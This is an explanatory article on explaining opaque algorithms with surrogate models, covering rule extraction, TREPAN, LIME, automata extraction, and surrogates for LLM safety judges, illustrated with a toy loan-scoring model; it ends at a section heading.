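# Explaining an opaque algorithm with a simpler model trained to copy it

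## What does it mean to explain a system with a model of the model?

Many of the systems that score loan applicants, rank job candidates or flag tax returns learned their behaviour from data, and nobody wrote down the rules they follow. There are two ways to explain such a system. A *decompositional* explanation is based on the system's internal parts, such as its weights, units or decision-tree branches. To produce a *pedagogical* explanation, an investigator works from outside the system. They send it inputs, record the outputs, train a simpler model to reproduce them, and offer that model as the explanation. The opaque system is called the *target system* and the simpler model is its *surrogate*. A pedagogical explanation is also called a "model-of-model".

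### One loan model, explained twice

Suppose a lender feeds five yes-or-no facts about each applicant into a scoring model. Steady income adds 6 points, a clean repayment record and savings add 4 each, a large existing debt subtracts 4, and applying online adds 0. The model approves anyone with more than 9 points. These numbers come from a toy network in Craven's (1996) doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*; the loan labels are an illustration.

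Someone who can see the weights can reason from them. Income and a clean record give 10 points. If the applicant has no large debt, nothing can pull that total down, because savings only add and the online form changes nothing. So "steady income, clean record, no large debt: approve" holds whatever the other two answers are. Without the debt condition the rule fails, since an applicant with a large debt and no savings drops to 6. The same reasoning on the remaining combinations gives three rules in all. The model approves an applicant with steady income who also has

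- a clean record and savings, or
- a clean record and no large debt, or
- savings and no large debt.

An investigator who cannot see the weights can still find the same three rules. With five yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 32 possible combinations. The investigator submits all 32, gets 8 approvals and 24 refusals, and looks for the shortest set of rules that sorts them correctly. These rules are a surrogate, a separate model that is fitted to the lender's decisions and does not use points.

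Real systems are harder to investigate. Thirty yes-or-no facts can describe more than a billion different applicants, so the outside investigator has to choose which ones to submit and generalise to the rest. The inside investigator also has difficulty, because even the networks of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights, as Craven points out, and their hidden units (the ones between input and output) often matched no concept that a person working in the field would recognise. Both investigators will usually end up with an approximation, and their approximations may differ.

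### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from rule extraction, the effort to turn a trained neural network into if-then rules. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces that effort to a routine Gallant published in 1988 for a simple network. Many early methods searched for rules by generating candidates and testing each against the network. With *n* yes-or-no inputs there are 3^*n* candidates, because each input can appear in a rule as a yes, appear as a no, or be left out. That makes 243 candidates for the lender's five facts and about 206 trillion for thirty. Researchers narrowed the search by limiting the length of the rules, or by extracting rules for one unit at a time, which meant assuming that each unit behaves roughly like an on-off switch.

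Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, recast rule extraction as a learning problem. A learning program normally gets a fixed set of examples labelled with the true answers. Here it learns the network's own input-output function, so the investigator can make up new inputs at will and have the network label them. Each such input is called a *query*. Because the labels are the network's outputs, the surrogate has to learn the network's mistakes too. The same idea underlies TREPAN, the decision-tree program they presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

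A year after the recasting, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) named the kinds of method and sorted existing ones along five dimensions. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists these as the form of the rules, their quality, the method's computational complexity, its portability between kinds of network, and its "translucency", meaning how far it looks into the network. Translucency has three values. Decompositional methods extract rules for each unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and map inputs directly to outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two, using some knowledge of the internals to help a learner that still produces input-to-output rules. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) credits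 the pedagogical approach to Craven and Shavlik and its name to Andrews and colleagues.

The term "pedagogical" seems to have been used more loosely in earlier work than it is now. Zhou classes a method called VIA as pedagogical, and its rules do map inputs directly to outputs. But as Craven describes, VIA tests each rule by passing ranges of activation forward and backward through the network's layers, which requires the weights. On this reading, a method was pedagogical because of the form of its rules, and only later did the term come to depend on whether the method needs access to the network's internals. In the stricter, current sense, a pedagogical explanation uses only inputs and outputs. Machine-learning researchers now more often call such methods "model-agnostic".

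Rule extraction then lost momentum. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, conceded that after nearly a decade of active research it had not had the impact it should have had. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on the subject and found that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and revived as interest in interpretability returned. The legal scholars Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, asked whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a usable right to an explanation of automated decisions. They borrowed the pedagogical/decompositional distinction from computer science and described a pedagogical explanation as a "model-of-a-model". Recent work in computer science still links surrogates to early rule extraction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a surrogate as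 an interpretable model that approximates a "teacher", and names TREPAN among the early examples.

The word "pedagogical" misleads people who meet it outside this tradition. In rule extraction, it means that the surrogate learns from the target system's answers, not that a lay reader will understand the result. Pégny (2020), in *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, uses the word in its everyday sense, for explaining an algorithm to citizens and policy-makers, and contrasts this with the scientific work of understanding how complex systems behave. Pégny treats the two as ends of a spectrum, using cases from the French administration that include the housing tax and the allocation of donor hearts. An explanation can easily be pedagogical in the everyday sense but not in the rule-extraction sense, or the reverse. The lender's points table would fit on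 a postcard, but it is a decompositional explanation. A surrogate with four hundred rules is pedagogical in the rule-extraction sense, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the bank said no.

### Inside or outside, whole system or one decision

Edwards and Veale draw another distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. A *model-centric* explanation describes the system in general and gives everyone the same information. A *subject-centric* explanation starts from one input record, such as one person's application. Computer scientists usually call these "global" and "local". Edwards and Veale avoid "global" because they expect it to confuse people across disciplines. They have a point, because in Craven's thesis "local" describes methods that work unit by unit inside the network, which is roughly what others call "decompositional".

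What an explanation covers does not depend on how anyone arrived at it. For example, an applicant with steady income, a clean record, no savings and a large debt scores 6 and is refused. An explanation here can combine coverage and method in any of the four possible ways.

| | Covers the whole system | Covers this one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| From inside | The points table and the cut-off of 9 | A total of 6 points, after losing 4 to the debt |
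| From outside | Three rules fitted to 32 recorded decisions | One rule fitted to five further queries, each changing a single answer: with savings, or without the debt, the applicant gets approval |

Systems in use also provide examples for these cells. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, can produce scores for how much each variable matters overall, which is an inside explanation of a whole system. Edwards and Veale note that the police in Durham, England, publicised such scores for a system that predicts reoffending.

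Surrogates provide only part of the information in either category. Model-centric information, as Edwards and Veale define it, also includes the model's purpose, the data behind it, its error rates and the tests it went through; a surrogate contributes what they call the "estimated global logics". For subject-centric information, they list four questions a person might ask: what change to their data would have altered the decision, which training records are most like theirs, what sort of people received similar treatment, and how reliable the system is for people like them. Querying the system is enough to answer the first question, but answering the second requires the training data.

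Edwards and Veale hoped better explanations would bring two benefits. If people could try out inputs around their own case, they might form a better *mental model*, a working picture of how the system behaves, and have sounder grounds for trusting and using it. Since a surrogate needs only queries, a firm might also allow one without disclosing the internals it keeps as trade secrets. The first benefit depends mainly on subject-centric exploration and the second on the pedagogical route, so an explanation could deliver one without the other.

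### Fidelity and accuracy

*Accuracy* is how often a model's outputs agree with the truth: whether the applicants it marks as safe do in fact repay. *Fidelity* is how often the surrogate's outputs agree with the target system's. For a target system *f* and a surrogate *g*,

F(g, f) = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ], with x drawn from D,

where D is a stated distribution of inputs, for instance last year's applicants. In practice an investigator estimates F as the percentage of test cases on which the two models agree. Where the output is a number, such as a credit score, exact agreement is too much to ask, and researchers report a measure of closeness instead. A common one is R², the share of the variation in the target's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

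The choice of D can change F considerably. Suppose the investigator replaces the three rules with one: approve anyone with steady income and a clean record. This surrogate agrees with the lender on 28 of the 32 possible profiles. It wrongly approves two that combine a large debt with no savings, and wrongly refuses two that have savings and no debt but a blemished record. If all profiles are equally common, F is 28/32, or 0.875. If those four profiles make up 40 percent of applicants, F is 0.6, although neither model has changed. Craven accordingly measured fidelity on held-out cases from the real distribution of data in each domain. A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without its D.

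A surrogate should be simple as well as faithful, since an outright copy of the target system would explain nothing. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes designing a surrogate as minimising the sum of two terms, one for faithfulness to the target and one for simplicity, with the simplicity term multiplied by a weight λ. If the score to minimise is the rate of disagreement plus λ times the number of rules, and all profiles are equally common, the one-rule surrogate scores 0.125 + λ and the three-rule surrogate scores 3λ. The one-rule surrogate is therefore better when λ exceeds 0.0625. The investigator picks λ before the fitting starts, judging how much disagreement to accept in return for a shorter explanation.

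Exact equivalence, g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain, is a stricter standard than a high F. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes it from "empirical fidelity" on a finite set of points. The lender's three rules meet this standard, so they make the points table redundant. Edwards and Veale generalize this point, asking why anyone would use an opaque system if a more interpretable one performed just as well. They expect that the surrogates people actually need will not match the original perfectly.

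Fidelity and accuracy can also conflict. If the lender's model misjudges an applicant, a surrogate can't both match the model and judge that applicant correctly. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Several research teams had found that the rules they extracted from a network generalised better than the network itself, and raising such rules to 100 percent fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's level. Zhou's answer is to decide the purpose first. Someone who wants a good, readable model for the task should go by accuracy and ignore fidelity. If the goal is to understand the network, fidelity is the right measure, and a surrogate that outperforms the network is a bad sign because it departs from what the network does.

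A close match between surrogate and model does not guarantee good predictions either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities, and found that some with high fidelity lost the gains that made the network better than simpler models. In several cases they did worse than plain linear models trained directly on the data. An applicant can learn from a faithful surrogate of the lender's model how the lender will probably decide, but checking whether the lender is right about who repays requires repayment records.

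## How is a simple model trained to copy a whole system?

A *global surrogate* is meant to copy the target system over all the inputs it will meet. Researchers have built global surrogates as decision trees, as sets of curves, and as small abstract machines that read text one symbol at a time. The procedure is much the same in each case:

1. Choose some inputs. They can be real records, such as last year's loan applications, or made-up ones.
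2. Query the target system with each input and record its output.
3. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs.
4. Measure the surrogate's fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Stop if the surrogate is faithful enough, or if it is already as large as a reader can follow. Otherwise make more queries and continue.

An investigator could instead fit the simple model to the true outcomes, such as who repaid. But Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) point out in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* that the simple model can match the target system much more closely when it is fitted to that system's outputs.

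In symbols, the investigator looks for the model *g* that minimises

E[ L(f(x), g(x)) ] + λ·C(g), with x drawn from D and g chosen from G.

As before, *f* is the target system, D is the stated distribution of inputs and λ is the weight on simplicity. G is the family of models that count as simple enough to read, such as all decision trees. L is the penalty for disagreeing with the target on one input, and C(*g*) is the complexity of the surrogate *g*. If L is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, the first term is 1 − F. For numerical outputs, L is usually the squared difference.

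C is the weakest part of this formula. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that the field recognised only decision trees, rules and linear models as readable. The studies that measured complexity did so by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. None of the work they reviewed had tested how long people take to understand an explanation. A low C(*g*) therefore means that the surrogate is small, but readers may still find it unclear.

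Finding the exact minimum is often too slow. Most programs set a limit on size instead of choosing λ, and build the surrogate one piece at a time, adding whichever piece helps most at that moment.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, a program Craven and Shavlik developed in the 1990s, copies a neural network as a decision tree. Each internal node tests something about the input, the result determines which node comes next, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the classification.

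TREPAN starts with the network's training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's own classifications. It then uses the network as an *oracle* that answers queries. TREPAN uses nothing else from the network, so it can also copy other kinds of opaque model.

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as a tree grows, because every question divides the examples into smaller groups. After four yes-or-no questions that split the examples evenly, 1,000 records leave only about 60 at each node, and a program that picks its fifth question from 60 records will often pick badly. TREPAN makes up the shortage by creating artificial cases and using the oracle to label them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. One of their data sets covered only 303 heart patients, so most of the cases used to choose every question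 in that tree were artificial.

An artificial case must be one that would reach the node. Suppose a node in a tree for the lender's model receives only applicants who have a steady income and also have savings, a clean record, or both. TREPAN draws random values for all five facts, making sure they satisfy both conditions. It draws each value from that feature's distribution in the training data, using frequency counts for categories and a smoothed curve for continuous quantities.

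Drawing each feature separately ignores links between features, so the program might query the network about a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The version in Craven's thesis partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach a given node, if a statistical test shows that those examples differ significantly from the ones higher up. Craven also considered sampling all possible inputs evenly, which would suit someone who wants equal fidelity everywhere. For many networks no concise tree achieves that, so TREPAN concentrates on the regions where real cases are likely to fall.

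TREPAN's questions can be more complex than those in an ordinary tree. An *m-of-n* test checks whether at least *m* of *n* listed conditions hold. Together, the lender's three rules mean that the model approves anyone who has steady income and at least two of the following: a clean record, savings, and no large debt. A tree with m-of-n tests can express this in two questions, whereas a tree that tests one fact at a time needs six.

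To find such a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. At the node for applicants with steady income, it might start with "clean record", move to "at least one of clean record and savings", and then to "at least two of clean record, savings and no large debt". Each step separates approvals from refusals better than the last, and the final test separates them perfectly. The search looks only one step ahead, so it can miss the best test on harder problems.

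Ordinary programs finish one branch of a tree before starting the next. TREPAN instead always expands the node where it has the most fidelity to gain. It gives each node *n* a priority score:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Reach is the estimated fraction of all inputs that arrive at a node, and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. TREPAN first expands the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), which is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node and on which the tree disagrees with the network. Suppose 40 percent of inputs reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90 percent of them. That node scores 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. A second node receives only 10 percent of inputs, but the tree agrees with the network on just half of them, so the node scores 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 and TREPAN expands it first. The order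 matters because the tree has a size limit, and each question added to a rarely visited branch leaves fewer for other branches.

Two rules determine when TREPAN stops growing the tree. Under the first, a node becomes a leaf when nearly all the cases that reach it belong to one class. In the experiments, TREPAN kept querying until there was less than a 5 percent chance that the most common class made up under 95 percent of cases. The second rule limits the number of internal nodes to a maximum set by the investigator. Craven and Shavlik chose 15, the number in a full binary tree with four tests on every path.

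### Why a tree taught by a network can beat a tree taught by data

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. They compared its trees with those of two programs that learn from the true labels, the standard program C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n tests. All figures are for test cases not used in training.

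| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of TREPAN tree to network | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy of network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of ID2-of-3 tree | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Internal nodes, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
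| Internal nodes, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

The TREPAN trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than both kinds of tree learned from the data. Their advantage over those trees was statistically significant on every task except promoters.

The TREPAN tree trained to copy the network did better than the C4.5 tree trained on the real diagnoses, partly because a faithful copy of a much better model must keep most of that model's advantage. On heart disease, the network classified 84.5 percent of patients correctly, and the TREPAN tree disagreed with it on 5.9 percent. Even if the TREPAN tree had been wrong in every disagreement, it would still have been 78.6 percent accurate, well above C4.5's 71.0 percent.

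C4.5 failed to find an equally good small tree on its own because it had too little data. Each question in a tree splits the patients into smaller groups, so a few hundred patients leave too few in each group after a few questions. TREPAN could generate as many cases as it needed. Real diagnoses are also noisy, because two patients with identical test results can turn out differently. The network always gives the same answer for the same input, so a tree trained on its answers has a more consistent pattern to fit. The m-of-n tests seem to have played a smaller part. ID2-of-3 uses them too, but it gained only 3.6 points over C4.5 on heart disease, compared with TREPAN's 10.8, and it did worse than C4.5 on promoters and voting.

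This depends on the network clearly outperforming a simple model. If its advantage is smaller than the disagreement between the network and the surrogate, the surrogate can lose all of that advantage. This happened with some of Eshbaugh's surrogates, which did worse than plain linear models despite high fidelity.

Craven and Shavlik also argued that their trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones, though they did not test this on readers. The node counts support the claim, especially for protein coding, but an m-of-n test takes more effort to read than a single question. When they counted every condition mentioned in a tree, their promoter trees averaged 23.8, compared with 11.2 for C4.5, and their heart trees averaged 20.8, compared with 17.5.

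### Sampling inside each leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate artificial inputs by fitting a *Gaussian mixture* to the training data and sampling from it. The mixture describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. One cloud might hold older patients with high cholesterol and another younger patients with low cholesterol. Sampling from these clouds preserves some of the links between features that TREPAN loses by drawing each feature separately.

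The program then grows a tree from these samples. To split a leaf, it draws new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, labels them with the target system, and chooses the question that best separates the labels. The clouds' simple shape lets the program sample directly from the region a leaf covers. An earlier method, the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang (1996), sampled from the whole input space and discarded inputs that didn't reach the leaf. If one input in a thousand reaches a leaf, that method needs about a million draws to collect a thousand useful cases.

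Bastani and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the extracted tree will almost certainly agree on almost all inputs with the "exact greedy tree", the tree that the same procedure would grow from unlimited data. This guarantee covers only sampling error. The exact greedy tree may itself be a poor copy of the target system, depending on whether a tree of that size can describe the target at all.

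They extracted trees from random forests, neural networks and control policies on 12 problems. On every problem, these trees had higher fidelity than those built by CART, a standard tree learner that generates no inputs of its own. The margin varied widely. For a forest that classifies prostate cancer cases, the extracted tree scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. For a forest that classifies skin diseases, the scores were 0.970 and 0.967.

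Extra samples also made the trees more repeatable, which matters because a reader who gets a different tree on each run has little reason to trust any particular branch. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, using 20,000 samples for each split, any two of them had the same question at an average of 67 percent of corresponding nodes, compared with 25 percent for born-again trees.

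A global surrogate can also reveal unexpected patterns in a model. In the diabetes example, the extracted tree gave a lower risk to patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, but suggested that such patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice about their risk. Using the model to target prevention would therefore miss patients who needed it. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was in both the forest and the data, so it was not an artefact of the tree. The forest predicted diabetes poorly, with an F1 score of only 0.24 against the true diagnoses, so the tree describes the predictions of a weak model.

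### One curve for each input

A tree is a poor way to describe a system that adds up many small effects. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used *additive models* instead. An additive model gives each input its own curve, reads off a contribution from each one, and adds the contributions together:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

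Here h₀ is a constant and h₁ is the curve for the first input, for example one showing how predicted risk changes with age. The training program chooses the curves that minimise the average squared difference between *g* and the network's output over the training examples. For classification, *g* copies the raw scores that the network later turns into probabilities. The network has to label the training set only once.

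If the lender disclosed applicants' scores as well as its decisions, an additive surrogate would reproduce the points table exactly. An investigator outside the system would then have the same explanation as someone who could see the weights.

The method has trouble when inputs interact. Suppose the lender subtracted 8 points for a large debt, but only from applicants without savings. No single curve for debt can express that. If all profiles were equally common, the best additive surrogate would subtract 4 points for debt from everyone and add 4 extra points for savings, so its score would be off by 2 points for every applicant. A reader would see a moderate penalty for all debtors and not learn that savings cancel it. Tan and colleagues can add terms for pairs or triples of inputs, which raises fidelity but makes the surrogate harder to read.

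One study compared two additive surrogates with three other ways of producing one curve for each input, on five data sets. The surrogates had a large advantage on some data sets and almost none on others. In copying a network that predicted loan risk scores, their typical error was about 1.7 points, against 3.9 for the best alternative. On a credit data set from the scoring company FICO, all five methods had similar errors, between 0.14 and 0.16.

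Another of their experiments tested the curves against a known answer. They trained a network to predict deaths from pneumonia, but first sorted measurements such as blood oxygen into a few broad ranges, so the network's output could only change at the boundaries between them. They then fitted an additive surrogate that used the original measurements. Its curves had steps at the expected boundaries, although its training data didn't mark them.

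### Automata that copy networks reading sequences

Trees and additive models need a fixed list of inputs, but *recurrent* networks read a sequence of any length, such as a string of characters, and update an internal state after each symbol. A natural surrogate for such a network is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It switches state when it reads a 1, stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and accepts the string if it ends in the state where it started.

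*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the target on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a *counterexample*, a string on which they differ. After each counterexample, L* makes more membership queries and proposes a corrected automaton.

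Membership queries are easy to answer, since the investigator just runs the network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately by building a second, rougher automaton from the network's internal states, grouping those states into regions and treating each region as one state. When the rough automaton and L*'s proposal disagree about a string, the researchers run the network on it. If L*'s proposal is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions in two and continue. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out, but agreement does not prove that either matches the network.

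Because this search reads the network's internal states, the method is eclectic rather than purely pedagogical. Weiss and colleagues also tested a purely pedagogical version, which looks for counterexamples by trying random strings. They trained two networks to recognise strings of letters and parentheses in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, so each extracted automaton was correct only up to some nesting depth. With random strings, the automata reached a depth of 2 for one network and 3 for the other, and matched the networks on 87 and 94 percent of the training strings. With the internal states, both automata reached a depth of 8 and matched the networks on 99.98 percent.

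Extraction was often exact on simpler targets. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks to imitate small, randomly generated automata, and in 36 cases they recovered an automaton equivalent to the original within 30 seconds.

Weiss and colleagues also tried to extract an automaton from a network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Extraction quickly produced counterexamples such as "25.net", which the network wrongly accepted as an email address. After 400 seconds it had not produced a usable automaton, and one proposal with 134 states did little better than chance. They suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton. A surrogate of this kind works when the network has learned something simple, and a failed extraction suggests that the network has not.

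Most current language models are *transformers*, which do not pass a single state from one symbol to the next. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how Zhang and colleagues nevertheless extracted finite automata from transformers in 2024, by approximating how a model's state changes as it generates text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the first formal translation of the transformers used to generate text into *weighted automata*, which assign a number to each string instead of just accepting or rejecting it. This translation still takes too much computation to be used for verifying language models of practical size.

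### Better guarantees for trees

TREPAN and its successors choose one question at a time, so they can miss a better tree of the same size. Newer solvers search for the best tree within a stated limit. They were designed to learn from data, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that they would build surrogates if the true labels were replaced with a target system's outputs. An investigator could also impose conditions, such as a maximum depth or a rule that higher income must never reduce an applicant's chances. If the resulting tree had low fidelity, the investigator would know that no tree within those limits fits the recorded outputs better.

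When the target system consists of trees, the copy can be exact. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to use a random forest's internal structure to compile it into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) introduced TRA, an algorithm that makes exact copies by querying the system, without access to its internal structure. On decision trees, TRA reached perfect fidelity orders of magnitude faster than earlier query-based methods. It can also certify that a copy of a tree or forest is equivalent to the original. These guarantees do not extend to neural networks, whose decision boundaries need not follow the straight cuts that trees make.

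Other recent work shows where a surrogate is unreliable. *ReasonX* (2026) gives each leaf of a surrogate tree its own fidelity estimate. For example, the one-rule copy of the lender's model approves anyone with steady income and a clean record. Its overall fidelity was 0.875 when all profiles were equally common. Drawn as a tree, it has three leaves. The leaf for applicants without steady income has a fidelity of 1, because the lender refuses all of them. The other two leaves, for applicants with steady income and either a clean or a blemished record, each have a fidelity of 0.75. The explanation is therefore less reliable for applicants with steady income than the overall figure suggests.

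A single global model can also hide differences in how the target system treats different groups, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns. *ExplainReduce* (2025) avoids this by generating many local surrogates, each of which copies the target only near one input, and building its global explanation from a small set that together cover the data. Language models can now also write surrogates from queries alone, as in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026).

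### Surrogates for language models that judge and classify

Text is difficult for all these methods because each word appears in few documents. A rule about a single word covers few cases, and a faithful surrogate can need hundreds of rules. Ramon and colleagues found the same problem in records of behaviour. In one data set, users had "liked" an average of 170 Facebook pages out of 55,814. They grouped the raw features into broader *metafeatures*, such as topics, and extracted rules about those. On nine data sets, these rules generally copied the target system better than rules about individual words or pages.

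Companies now use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a prompt is harmful. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues built rule-based surrogates for such judges from concepts rather than words. A second language model suggests concepts that might support or oppose each verdict. The program then uses LIME, a query-based method, to estimate which words influenced the judge, and drops any concept that those words do not support.

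In one example, a judge wrongly marked a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. According to the explanation, it did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". A program called GloVE merges thousands of such concepts into broader ones and produces a short list of rules in the same because-and-despite form.

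Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with a decision tree that uses individual words, testing both on two judges and seven data sets. For the judge Granite Guardian, GloVE's rules matched the judge's verdicts on 71 to 98 percent of prompts, while the word tree matched them on 22 to 71 percent. For the second judge, Llama Guard, GloVE's rules matched on 57 to 97 percent, and the word tree did as well or better on six of the seven data sets.

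On a data set called XSTest, the word tree agreed with the judge, Llama Guard, on 63 percent of prompts but had an F1 score of 0.08, which suggests that it mostly repeated the judge's more common verdict. GloVE agreed on 60 percent, with an F1 score of 0.66. Still, agreement of about 60 percent is low for a yes-or-no question, and GloVE's fidelity depends on both the judge and the data.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead set a limit on disagreement and look for the smallest number of variables that stays within it. This problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so their program looks for a good answer without guaranteeing the best one.

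J-Miner, another eclectic method, copies language models that developers have trained further for one classification task, such as detecting toxic comments. It translates the classifier's internal activity into words from the model's vocabulary, which can include words that aren't in the text. A negative review might activate "worse" without containing it. J-Miner keeps the words whose activity differs most between the classifier's two answers and uses them to fit a points table much like the lender's.

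Across six yes-or-no tasks, a rule using one of these variables reproduced 76.7 percent of the classifiers' decisions, and a rule using 16 reproduced 88.8 percent. Always giving the more common answer would have matched 50 to 57 percent. Gao and colleagues also fitted rules to the words in the text, which requires no access to the model's internals. On the five tasks where they could compare the two approaches at every size, a rule using 32 words reproduced 74.6 percent of decisions, while a rule using a single internal variable reproduced 80.4 percent.

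Gao and colleagues then trained a small separate network to predict the internal variables from the text, so that the rules could run without the original classifier. This version agreed with the classifier on 91.1 percent of cases. Also training the small network on the classifier's decisions raised agreement to 93.3 percent, but did not make its predictions of the internal variables more faithful. The rules remained readable, but their inputs now came from a second opaque network. J-Miner's rules also matched the classifiers less often when the classifiers were wrong, giving the same wrong answer in 66.2 percent of 281 such test cases.

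## How can a simple model explain one decision?

A global surrogate has to cover every possible case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Edwards and Veale call this by its computer science name, the "curse of dimensionality", and argue that explanation becomes more feasible when it focuses on the region around one case. Thirty yes-or-no facts can describe about a billion different applicants, but only 465 of them differ from a given applicant in one or two answers. A local surrogate only has to copy the target system in a region like that, so it can be much simpler than a global one.

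Focusing a simple model on one decision doesn't always make that decision clear. Edwards and Veale draw a chart of two refused applicants. The first only has to raise one value to be approved. The second sits in a small pocket of refusals and could be approved by raising or lowering either value, which would leave most people wondering why the pocket is there. Some inputs also mean little to anyone. LinkedIn has claimed to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user, and many of them describe things like how long someone takes to click.

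### LIME

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a reader can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels. For a loan applicant they could be the five answers on the form.
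2. Make altered copies of the case by switching off parts at random, for example by deleting words, greying out patches or reversing answers.
3. Query the target system with each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using only a few of the parts.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

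ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

π_x(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

*x* is the case to explain and ξ(x) is its explanation. The target system is *f*, and f(z) is usually the probability it gives to one answer. The surrogate *g* comes from a family G, in this case linear models. Each altered copy has two forms: *z* is the target system's input, and *z′*, the surrogate's input, lists which parts of the copy are switched on or off. The sum runs over all the copies. D measures the distance between a copy and the original, and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weight π_x falls as that distance grows. Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. For text and images, it limits *g* to K parts by being zero up to that number and infinite above it.

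LIME makes the same trade-off between disagreement and complexity as a global surrogate, but gives nearby inputs more weight. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

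Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so testing on them did not expose the problem.

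LIME can only find patterns that its list of parts can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of image patches can explain. They also acknowledge that no linear model may fit the target system if it is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained.

### What LIME would find in the lender's model

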